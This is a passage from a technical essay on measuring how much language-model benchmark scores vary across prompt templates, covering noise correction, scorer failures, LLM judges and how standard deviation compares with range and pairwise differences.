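$$s^2_{\text{true}} = s^2_{\text{measured}} - s^2_{\text{noise}}.$$

If the templates are nearly equal, the noise variance is the average share of items that change between two templates, divided by twice the number of items. In the worked example, that is $0.20/500 = 0.0004$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.020.

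Model A's scores on the eleven ordinary templates have a variance of about 0.0002, less than the expected sampling variance, so the estimated true variance is negative. Researchers usually report such an estimate as zero, meaning that the data show no real difference between the templates. Model B's twelve scores have a variance of 0.0067, and subtracting 0.0004 for sampling noise lowers the SD only from 0.082 to 0.079. Nearly all of B's variation would remain with a much larger benchmark.

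Correcting the measured spread for noise requires subtracting variances rather than spreads, because only the variances add up. If noise with an SD of 0.020 contributed to the SD of 0.04 that Sclar and colleagues measured, the true SD would be $\sqrt{0.0016 - 0.0004}$, or 0.035. For 500 normal scores, the expected spread would then fall from 0.24 to 0.21. Subtracting the spread due to noise would wrongly give 0.12.

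The result is a single figure for the whole set of templates, so it can't correct any one template's score. For A's twelve templates, the result would be a large true variance, almost entirely because of the template that scored 0.35.

### Repeating random answers

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the selection of items. Averaging the scores of $K$ answers for each item under each template reduces the variance from prediction noise to $1/K$ of its single-answer value, but doesn't change the variance from data noise.

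Pairing and averaging can make much smaller differences detectable. Wang gives the example of models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the comparison ignores that two models answered the same questions, their scores must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

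Some apparent prompt sensitivity is mostly generation noise. *p1* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, generated 128 responses for each system prompt (the standing instructions given before a user's question) and subtracted the variance between responses from the total to estimate the variance between system prompts. On AIME 24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the variance between system prompts was smaller than the variance between responses to the same one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) collected 20 responses to each of three framings of a question. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, the variation within one framing was several times larger than the extra variation between framings.

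Setting the temperature (the control for randomness) to zero doesn't entirely remove variation between runs, because parallel computation on the hardware can still change an answer. Running one template twice at the chosen settings is a useful check before assuming that repeats are unnecessary.

All these remedies address chance variation between items or answers. They do not remove an error that recurs across items, such as a scorer rejecting one template's answer format. Adding items only makes the measurement of that error more precise.

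### How much variance comes from prompts

Four studies from 2026 separate prompt effects from other sources of variation or test whether the effects persist. Their figures appear to contradict each other because the studies count different things as prompt effects.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, define it per item. They made 15 kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, extra spaces, added personas and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was right. With $Y$ for correctness, $D$ for the item, $P$ for the change and $R$ for the run, the variance splits into

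$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D, P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\text{Var}_R(Y \mid D, P)\big].$$

The three terms measure how much items differ in difficulty, how much correctness on the same item changes with the prompt, and how much repeated runs of the same prompt differ. The prompt term made up roughly half of the variance for most openly available models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the prompt term includes any variation between runs, which is why they call their figures an upper bound.

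Prompts can account for a large share of the variance even when there is no gap between template scores. In the worked example, suppose every template has a true accuracy of 0.80. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is then 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16. With many templates, the average variance within an item is half the rate at which answers change between two templates, or 0.10. The *Brittlebench* method would therefore attribute about 60% of the variance to prompts, even though the true spread in accuracy is zero. That percentage is useful to someone who needs a consistent answer to each question, but it can't be converted into a gap in accuracy.

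Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the two effects. One term describes how far a template raises or lowers scores in general, and another describes how it changes the results on particular items. Leaving out the terms for temperature and for different models, the variance of an average score over $N$ items, $V$ templates and $R$ repeats is

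$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{template}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}.$$

The true gap between template scores depends on $\sigma^2_{\text{template}}$, which does not shrink with more items. Adding items does shrink the item-by-template term, which contains all the disagreement in the worked example.

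Messing applied the method to 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four templates, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. All the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions made up about 80%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the templates, a spread of 1.4 points. The 2.7% can't be compared directly with the *Brittlebench* figures, because it is a share of the variance of an average, after division by the numbers of questions and templates, while the *Brittlebench* figures are shares of the variance of single answers.

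The small prompt share also depends on Messing's decision to exclude a fifth template. That template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. If Messing had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. One template out of five would have reversed the conclusion, so a variance decomposition does not protect against an outlier template.

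Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) also measure an effect for each template in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They used 10 prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
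| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated responses to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remainder comes from prompts that suit some models better than others. With only one response per prompt, the variation in the last row couldn't be separated from the prompt effect, and for the number of ideas it is eight times as large as that effect. Five of the ten prompts used strategies that could change the quality of the ideas, such as giving the model a creative persona, so the 36.4% is not an estimate of sensitivity to harmless rewording. The study also used only one object, the bottle, so it can't show whether the same prompts would do well with another.

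Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether prompts keep the same ranking when the test items change, rather than dividing up the variance. They ran 20 prompts on three small open models, using MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew five random subsets each of 50, 100 and 200 items, and tested all 20 prompts on every subset. The models generated answers without random sampling, so the differences between subsets came from the items.

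On GSM8K, the average correlation between the prompt rankings from two subsets was 0.46 to 0.76 with 50 items per subset, depending on the model, and 0.67 to 0.91 with 200. The best prompt was much less stable. Even with 200 items, two subsets had the same best prompt at most 30% of the time for any combination of model and benchmark, and for one model on MMLU, each of the five subsets had a different best prompt. Du and colleagues found that mainly prompts with similar average scores changed places, while clearly poor prompts stayed near the bottom whichever items were used.

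## Checking whether an extreme template shows a model failure or a scoring failure

Model A scored 0.35 on one template and between 0.78 and 0.83 on the other eleven, using the same items, and that gap is too large to be noise. The model may get most questions wrong under that template. Or it may give correct answers in a form that the scorer misses, reach its length limit before answering, or follow an instruction that no longer describes the task. A researcher can usually tell which by reading the outputs.

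### How to inspect the worst template

The best outputs to read first are those for items the model got right under an ordinary template and wrong under the worst one, because these items produce the gap. If A was right on 200 of 250 items under the ordinary template and on 88 under the worst, there are at least 112 such items. A random sample of fifty is enough to reveal any common fault, since a fault that appears in none of the fifty probably affects fewer than 6% of such items.

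The next step is to count how many outputs, over all items, contain an answer the scorer recognises, whether right or wrong. If the scorer treats everything else as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v \times c,$$

where $v$ is the share of outputs with a recognised answer and $c$ is the accuracy among those outputs. A's 0.35 could be 0.42 × 0.83, in which case the model is as accurate as usual whenever the scorer finds an answer. It could also be 1.00 × 0.35, in which case the scorer finds an answer every time and most are wrong. The product doesn't prove that the unrecognised outputs were correct, because the model may give clear answers mainly to easy questions. It does show where to look.

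Sclar and colleagues measured $v$ for their 2023 models under their stricter scoring rule, which checks the start of the output. The correlation with accuracy was 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Some correlation is inevitable because every correct output is also valid, and the figures combine differences between tasks and between formats. But the strict rule also gave much larger spreads, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model, compared with 7.5 points for probability ranking, which always picks a valid option. Invalid outputs therefore probably cause many low template scores under strict scoring, but they don't account for all prompt sensitivity.

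The researcher should then score the same outputs with a different scorer and mark a sample by hand to check the new scorer. The new scorer has to be used on every template, because using it only on the worst one would mark that template more generously than the others. If an output stops before reaching an answer, re-scoring can't help, and the researcher has to raise the length limit and run all the templates again.

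The last check is whether the template still sets the same task. The template should list all the options, state the basis for choosing among them and make clear how to refer to the chosen option. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should judge this, for the reasons given earlier.

| What the inspection finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Clear answers, mostly wrong, to an unchanged task | Keep the score |
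| Correct answers in the requested form that the scorer misses | Repair the scorer and re-score every template |
| Outputs that reach the length limit before an answer | Raise the limit and rerun every template |
| Answers that ignore a clearly requested form | Keep the score, and also report accuracy with a more lenient scorer |
| A template that changes the task | Exclude it and report the exclusion |

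### Why the rule has to come first

A low score is a good reason to inspect a template but not a reason to delete it. Deleting the lowest-scoring template narrows the spread whatever caused the score. Suppose twelve templates are equally good and each score has a noise SD of 0.02. The expected spread is 0.065, and removing the lowest score reduces it to 0.055. If the low score came from a real model failure, deleting the template removes what a robustness test should find. Statistics that give little weight to extreme templates don't replace inspection either, because they hide both model failures and scoring failures.

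Inspecting only the worst template also introduces bias, because a scorer can make mistakes in the model's favour. For example, it can extract the correct letter from a sentence in which the model rejects that option. Such errors raise the highest score, and reading only the worst template's outputs won't reveal them. The best template and one from the middle need the same inspection.

A rule written in advance limits these choices. In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, Li (2026) counts a wrong answer as a model error only if it passes three checks. The reworded prompt must keep the facts, operations and correct answer of the original task, the extracted answer must be the model's actual final answer, and that answer must really differ from the key. Li applied this rule to small open models on 12 to 18 hand-written reasoning tasks. In one round, automatic scoring found 26 mismatches from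 13 distinct prompts. Reviewers confirmed errors for 12 of the prompts and rejected the other because of how the model had formatted a yes-or-no answer. In two earlier rounds, they confirmed 32 errors and excluded one case, then confirmed five and excluded one.

Nearly all of those failures were real, but the study's design made that likely. Many of the tasks contained tempting shortcuts, some prompt variants added a misleading sentence, and the scorer accepted a number inside a sentence or a yes followed by an explanation. Li also leaves disputed cases out of the error count. This is a cautious way to show that a model fails, but it may make a model look more robust than it is. When measuring a spread, it is better to report the result both with disputed cases counted as errors and without.

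### A step-by-step template with a first-character scorer

The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee contains an unusually clear scoring failure. They tested five templates on the same 500 items from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Four templates asked for the answer directly, but differed in whether they had an instruction, where it came, and whether they included worked examples. The fifth told the model to think step by step and then give the letter of the correct answer on the last line.

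The scorer took the first character of the output as the answer if it was a valid option letter, and otherwise searched for a line containing only an option letter. Under the fifth template, most outputs began with a word such as "The" or "Let" and gave the answer inside a sentence. A last line such as "The correct answer is B" followed the template's instructions but received no credit. The scorer could also mistake the first letter of an ordinary word for an answer, so an output beginning "Based on" would count as B.

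Karmakar and Chatterjee then tried two repairs. The first searched the stored text for phrases such as "Final answer:" followed by a letter and, if it found none, looked for a lone letter near the end. The second, constrained decoding, added "Final answer:" to the model's own reasoning and let the model generate only A, B, C or D.

| Model | Mean of the four direct templates | Spread of those four | Step-by-step, original scorer | Step-by-step, phrase search | Step-by-step, constrained decoding |
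|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.046 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.370 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |

With the original scorer, all five models scored below chance (0.25 for four options) on the step-by-step template. A score below chance is a warning sign, because a model that guessed in the right format would do better. On average, phrase search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy and constrained decoding recovered 102.7%. The second figure exceeds 100% because Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-4B did better with reasoning than their average without it. Neither repair turned more than 14 of a model's 500 answers from right to wrong.

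For Qwen-2.5-7B, the spread can depend heavily on the scorer. The spread over the four direct templates is 0.048. Adding the fifth template with its original score of 0.104 would raise it to at least 0.79, because the best of the four can't score below their mean of 0.897. Scoring the fifth template with phrase search would give a spread of about 0.2, while constrained decoding would leave it at 0.048. The two repairs differ because the model sometimes repeated a letter or ran out of room, and phrase search then picked up an early letter. Constrained decoding always gets an answer, but it makes the model choose again, so it doesn't purely re-score the old output. The spread of about 0.2 reflects some real model misbehaviour as well as some search errors.

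Karmakar and Chatterjee left the fifth template out of all their spreads because, on ARC-Challenge, it reflected an interaction with the scorer "rather than ordinary robustness". They had good evidence for this because they had re-scored the outputs. But they also excluded the template on their three classification benchmarks, where it changed the requested output format without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Their stated reason doesn't cover those cases. For ARC-Challenge, they could have kept the template and used its constrained-decoding scores, which would leave the spread unchanged for four of the five models and raise Phi-4-mini's by less than 0.01.

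They recommend publishing the exact scoring rule with each template and keeping the full text of every output. Anyone who later suspects a mismatch can then re-score the results, which is impossible if the researcher saved only right and wrong marks.

### Ten models, and one suspicious spread

Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the spread of ten models on five benchmarks, excluding the fifth template. In SST-2, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it identifies how two sentences relate logically, and in AG News, it identifies the topic of a news story. MMLU-Pro contains difficult knowledge questions with ten options. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

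| Model | Size | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6B | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.048 | 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2B | 0.500 | 0.254 | 0.374 | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7.0B | 0.916 | 0.538 | 0.754 | 0.568 | 0.260 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0B | 0.456 | 0.254 | 0.494 | 0.370 | 0.156 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.374 | 0.046 | 0.106 |
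| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 0.270 | 0.110 | 0.536 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1B | 0.028 | 0.402 | 0.610 | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7B | 0.398 | 0.008 | 0.456 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0B | 0.296 | 0.160 | 0.464 | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0B | 0.202 | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.098 | 0.036 |

The spread did not consistently fall with model size, which it would if larger models were more robust. The rank correlations between size and spread were 0.26 on SST-2, 0.47 on MNLI, −0.24 on AG News, 0.02 on ARC-Challenge and 0.30 on MMLU-Pro. With only ten models, a correlation must reach about ±0.65 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could still exist. Even so, size is a poor guide to any one model's spread. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini had a spread of 0.084 (95% interval 0.050 to 0.120), while Mistral-7B, at nearly twice the size, had a spread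 of 0.500 (0.448 to 0.546).

A small spread in the table can come from low scores rather than robustness. The five models in the ARC-Challenge test averaged only 0.16 to 0.29 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 0.10, so their scores had little room to fall.

DeepSeek-R1-7B has the largest spread on every benchmark, including 0.916 on SST-2. Since no score can exceed 1, its worst SST-2 template scored at most 0.084, while guessing between the two labels would score about 0.5. Either the model reversed almost every label or the scorer found no valid answer in most of the outputs.

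The second explanation seems more likely. The model learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the direct templates allowed only 32 tokens for the answer (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that starts by reasoning would often reach that limit before giving an answer. This can't have happened with all four templates, because at least one scored 0.916 or more. Something in that template, such as worked examples, may have led the model to answer at once.

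This is a conjecture, because Karmakar and Chatterjee report no repaired scores for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Reading the model's outputs under its worst template would show whether it is right. If it is, they excluded one template because of a scoring problem and kept another with a similar problem. This would also affect their comparison with model size, since removing DeepSeek-R1-7B lowers all five correlations, including a drop from 0.26 to 0.12 for SST-2.

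### How much sensitivity disappears with another scorer

Hua and colleagues compared conventional scorers with a language model acting as judge, and attributed much of the previously reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring. They gave the judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and ignores what it would write. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the twelve templates, with an SD of 0.28. With the judge, the SD was 0.005. However, Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is too wide for an SD that small.

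The format of the templates may explain the difference. Some labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and five of the twelve asked for the answer in a particular form, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model following that instruction would start with "I", so the probability of a bare "B" at that point may have little to do with the option it would choose. Hua and colleagues don't give scores for each template, so this explanation remains untested.

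Replacing likelihood scoring with a judge also changes what is scored, because the judge reads a written answer, whereas likelihood scoring uses probabilities taken before the model has written anything. The comparison shows that measured sensitivity depends heavily on the scoring method, but unlike the ARC-Challenge repairs, it doesn't re-score the same outputs. Sclar and colleagues regarded probability ranking as the more forgiving method. Their view is compatible with the comparison, since ranking prevents invalid answers but can still select an option that the model wouldn't have written.

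Hua and colleagues also measured how consistent the model rankings were across templates. They ranked the models under each template, computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of templates, and averaged the correlations.

| Benchmark | Conventional scorer | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
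| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

The fair comparison is between the two columns that cover the same models, four on each of the first four benchmarks. (For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 for the conventional scorer, not 0.59.) The last column is higher partly because it adds three commercial models, which were easy to rank on ARC-Challenge because they were clearly stronger than the open ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge raised the correlation among the four open models only to 0.50. Their order still changed considerably between templates, because of wording, noise or both.

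A scorer doesn't have to be a language model to give stable scores, as long as it can recognise a correct answer written in a different form. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scorer used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equivalent, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

The judged scores were also stable for an older model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Its SD across templates fell from 0.141 with conventional scoring to 0.018 with the judge, while its average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56. Hua and colleagues also report that more than 100 templates on ARC-Challenge gave a variance close to that of the original twelve, so the stability on that benchmark is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of templates.

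### Checking the judge

A judge is another scorer, so it needs its own check. Hua and colleagues compared theirs with three students who marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark. The students did not know the paper's topic and counted ambiguous answers as wrong. Across all the answers, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92. It was 1.00 on OpenbookQA but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks for short free-form answers about stories. The students also had trouble agreeing with one another on NarrativeQA, where a similar agreement statistic was 0.69.

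The students marked answers from only one model per benchmark, so the judge could still be less accurate with other models. Results from a second judge suggest that this can happen. On ARC-Challenge, the SD for most models was nearly the same whether GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge. For Gemini's own answers, however, the SD was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.020 with Gemini. One template scoring 7 points below eleven equal ones would be enough to produce an SD of 0.020. Gemini's judging may therefore have created an outlier template, but confirming this would require the individual verdicts.

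Judges are also sensitive to their own prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two judging prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 trials of each. The wording changed the majority verdict on several questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges of how well AI agents use software tools. Minor prompt changes, such as removing an instruction about the default score, shifted a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 points, while changing the temperature moved one judge's score by at most 0.6 points. A 5-point shift would be as large as the whole spread among A's eleven ordinary templates.

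An error that affects all templates equally cancels when one template's score is subtracted from another's, so a judge can be too strict or too lenient without distorting the spread much. An error that depends on the template can distort it more. For example, a judge may tend to reject long answers when one template produces longer answers than the rest. The researcher should therefore use the same judging prompt for every template and hand-mark some outputs from each. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured judging prompt as a new instrument that needs its own reliability test. By that standard, a researcher who rewrites the judging prompt after seeing a surprising score should repeat the hand-marking and re-score the outputs from every template.

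### When a formatting error counts as a failure

Hua and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong form as correct. This is reasonable for measuring a model's knowledge, but software often has to read the output. If a program accepts only a single letter and the model writes a paragraph, the program gets no answer, even if the paragraph ends with the right option. A strict scorer is accurate for that system because it counts the response as a failure, while a judge would mark it correct.

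Karmakar and Chatterjee report a failure of this kind. After each answer, they asked the model to reply with only its confidence, written as a decimal. On SST-2, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for at least 94% of items under three of the four direct templates, but for only 0.2% under the fourth. Under that template, the share rose to 32% when they asked for a percentage instead. A program that depended on the decimal would have failed on almost every item under the fourth template and worked well under the others.

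Whether such an error belongs in the spread depends first on whether the template clearly requested the form that the scorer required. A model that writes three paragraphs after an instruction to give only the letter has failed to follow the instruction. The models that reasoned step by step on ARC-Challenge followed their instructions, so their low scores came from the scorer. It also depends on how the real system will read the output. A developer whose program uses constrained decoding should use Qwen-2.5-7B's 0.896. A developer whose program reads the first character would get about 0.104 from the same template, but should change the program before concluding that the model is at fault.

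Researchers often don't know how other people will read the outputs, so it is best to report each template's accuracy under both a strict and a lenient scorer, along with the share of outputs in which the strict scorer finds an answer. If A's bad template scores 0.35 with the strict scorer and 0.81 with the lenient one, a developer can probably fix the problem with a better parser. If it scores 0.35 with both, the model is getting the questions wrong and the template should be included in the spread.

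## Standard deviation and other measures that use every template

Suppose the outputs confirm A's 0.35 and the template stays in the set. The spread ignores ten of the twelve scores, so a natural response is to use a statistic that includes them all. The most familiar is the standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the score of template $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ scores. It is 0.132 for A and 0.082 for B, so B still looks more robust, as it did with the spread.

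### What one bad template does to the SD

Removing A's worst template reduces A's SD ninefold, from 0.132 to 0.014, almost as large a drop as that in A's spread, from 0.48 to 0.05. Removing B's worst template only reduces B's SD to 0.074. A's worst template has so much influence because the SD formula squares each score's distance from the mean. Its score of 0.35 is 0.418 below A's mean, and the square of that distance makes up 91% of the sum of squared distances.

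A simple case gives the general size of the effect. Let $n-1$ templates have the same score and one template score $R$ lower. The mean is then $R/n$ below the common score, and the variance is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\left[(n-1)\left(\frac{R}{n}\right)^2+\left(\frac{(n-1)R}{n}\right)^2\right]=\frac{R^2}{n}.$$

The spread is $R$ and the SD is $R/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.29 times the spread for twelve templates and 0.10 times for 100. Adding good templates therefore slowly reduces the effect of a single failure on the SD, but not on the spread.

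The SD is still not resistant to outliers, because it grows in proportion to $R$. If A's worst score fell from 0.35 to 0.05, its spread would rise by 63% and its SD by 65%. One bad value can move the SD as far as the 0-to-1 range of accuracy allows, which is why its breakdown point is zero.

The dilution also stops if new failures keep appearing as templates are added. If 2% of all plausible templates fail as badly as A's worst one, the SD over a very large set approaches about 0.065. A random set of twelve almost never gives that value, since 78% of such sets contain no failing template and have an SD of about 0.014, and 19% contain exactly one and have an SD of about 0.13.

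A bad template can inflate the SD so much that an outlier test misses it. Some researchers flag any value more than three SDs from the mean, but in a set of $n$ scores no value can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ SDs away. For ten templates the limit is 2.85, so the rule can never flag anything. For twelve it is 3.18, and A's worst template, at 3.16 SDs below the mean, is barely flagged. The same template is about 32 SDs below the mean of the other eleven, using their SD, so it is better to leave a suspect template out of the mean and SD used to judge it.

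This problem disappears with hundreds of templates. Mizrahi and colleagues used the SD to check whether a benchmark's original instruction was typical, by measuring how many SDs its score was from the average over all the paraphrases. For Alpaca-13B, an early open model, the original instruction scored more than one SD above the average on seven of ten LMENTRY tasks. Testing only the original instruction would have overestimated how well the model does with other wordings.

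### How far the SD and the spread can differ

For a given spread $R$, the SD has to lie between two limits:

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}\ \le\ s\ \le\ \frac{R}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}.$$

The lower limit holds because the highest and lowest scores are $R$ apart, so their squared distances from the mean add up to at least $R^2/2$. The sum over all scores equals $R^2/2$ when the other scores lie halfway between those two. The upper limit holds because every score lies within $R/2$ of the halfway point, so the squared distances from that point add up to at most $nR^2/4$. The sum about the mean can't be larger, because the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. The sum reaches $nR^2/4$ only when half the scores are at each end, so for odd $n$ the maximum is slightly lower.

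Dividing the SD by the spread therefore gives some information about the pattern of scores.

| Pattern of scores | SD ÷ spread, 12 templates | 100 templates | 500 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high, one low, the rest halfway between | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| One outlier, the rest equal | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Normal (typical value) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
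| Half at each end | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With twelve templates, the ratio is poor at detecting a single outlier. A's ratio is 0.28 and B's is 0.31, but ratios vary by more than this between samples of twelve drawn from a normal distribution. With 100 templates or more, a ratio far below the normal value is good evidence that a few extreme templates set the spread. A high ratio is informative even with twelve templates, because it can only occur if several scores are bunched towards each end.

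The limits also show that an SD reveals little about the worst template. Sclar and colleagues consider their median SD of about 0.04 high, because they read a large SD as a greater chance of getting a dissimilar score when choosing a format. That is fair, since two formats picked at random differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times the SD in root-mean-square terms, or about 5.7 percentage points here. But with 500 formats, an SD of 0.04 is compatible with any spread from 0.08 to the full width of the accuracy scale, so someone worried about the worst case still needs the lowest score.

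### Checking published figures against the limits

The ratio of SD to range is useful when a paper gives both but no individual scores. Hua and colleagues found that Gemma-2's likelihood scores on ARC-Challenge ran from 0.25 to 0.90 with an SD of 0.28, which gives a ratio of 0.43. With a single outlier, one template at 0.25 and the other eleven at 0.90, the SD would be only 0.19 and the ratio 0.29.

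Suppose instead that $k$ of the twelve templates scored 0.25 and the others 0.90. The SD is then

$$s = R\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}},$$

which comes to 0.25 for two failing templates and 0.29 for three. By symmetry, ten or nine failing templates give the same two values. Hua and colleagues don't state which form of the SD they used. The form that divides by $n$ gives 0.28 for three or nine failures, matching their figure. The mean would separate the two cases, since it would be between 0.74 and 0.79 with two or three failures and between 0.36 and 0.41 with nine or ten.

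This is only a rough reconstruction, since real scores need not fall into two groups, but it does rule out a single bad template among eleven good ones. Guessing among four options would also give a score of 0.25, which fits the idea that the scoring method broke down completely for some templates. Five templates asked for a set form of words. If those five scored 0.25 and the other seven scored 0.90, the SD would be 0.33, so the required wording alone doesn't neatly explain the figures.

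The same limits show why the judged range of 0.17 for Gemma-2, in the preprint by Hua and colleagues, can't go with an SD of 0.005. With that SD, twelve scores can span at most

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{2 \times 11} \approx 0.023,$$

and a range of 0.17 would need an SD of at least 0.036. The range is probably the wrong figure, because the preprint also lists SDs of 0.0046 and 0.0048 for the same model under two different judges. A range of 0.017 would fit, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point, but that is a guess. The error doesn't hurt their argument. If the SD is right, the choice of template moved Gemma-2's judged accuracy by about 2 points at most, which makes their case stronger than the printed range suggests.

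### Reading an SD when the scores are not normal

People often read a figure such as B's 0.75 ± 0.08 as the range in which about two thirds of values fall. That works for B, since eight of its twelve scores lie between 0.67 and 0.83. For A, the same notation gives 0.77 ± 0.13, which suggests scores spread from 0.64 to 0.90. But eleven of A's twelve scores lie between 0.78 and 0.83, all above the mean, and the other is 0.35.

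Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) raise this objection about a related quantity in *What Did I Do Wrong?* They had models classify texts under 30 rephrasings of the same instruction, and measured how much the predicted class varied for each text. Because these values were far from normally distributed, they warned that the SD could give "a misleading message of instability" and moved the SDs to an appendix. Their warning is about variation between texts rather than between template scores, but A's scores have the same problem.

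The objection applies to reading the SD as a typical range, as most people will. It doesn't affect calculations that need a variance, such as subtracting sampling noise or estimating the error of an average over templates. Readers are likely to misread an SD published without the individual scores, and a list of twelve scores fits on one line.

### The average difference between two templates

A measure that is easier to interpret is the average gap between two templates. The researcher takes every pair, subtracts the lower score from the higher, and averages the results:

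$$d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The average absolute difference between pairs of templates is the expected difference between the results of two people who each pick a different template at random. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. The average is 0.090 for A and 0.098 for B, so A is slightly more robust by this measure, whereas B is more robust by the SD.

The order changes because the SD is based on squared differences. The average squared difference between pairs is exactly $2s^2$, so a pair 0.46 apart counts over 500 times as much in the SD as a pair 0.02 apart, compared with 23 times as much in the plain average. If one template scores $R$ below $n-1$ equal ones, the average difference is $2R/n$, which shrinks faster than the SD, $R/\sqrt{n}$, as $n$ grows.

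A's bad template still dominates the result. It belongs to only 11 of the 66 pairs, but those pairs contribute 85% of the total, and without them A's average falls to 0.017. The two models' averages, 0.090 and 0.098, are nearly equal for different reasons. The models are easier to tell apart by the share of pairs that differ by more than some margin. With a margin of 5 points, that share is 17% for A and 68% for B. A researcher who swapped one reasonable template for another would probably have got about the same result for A, but probably not for B.

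Another advantage of the average difference over the spread is that testing more templates doesn't systematically raise it. Its average over all possible sets of four of the twelve templates equals its value for the full twelve, and the same is true of the variance. Studies with different numbers of templates can therefore be compared directly if they draw templates at random from the same population, although a small set may still miss a rare failure.

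Sampling noise raises all these measures. In the earlier example with 250 items and equally good templates, noise with an SD of 0.020 would produce an average difference of about 0.023 between two templates. The average difference among A's eleven ordinary templates is smaller, at 0.017.

### The best score and the average

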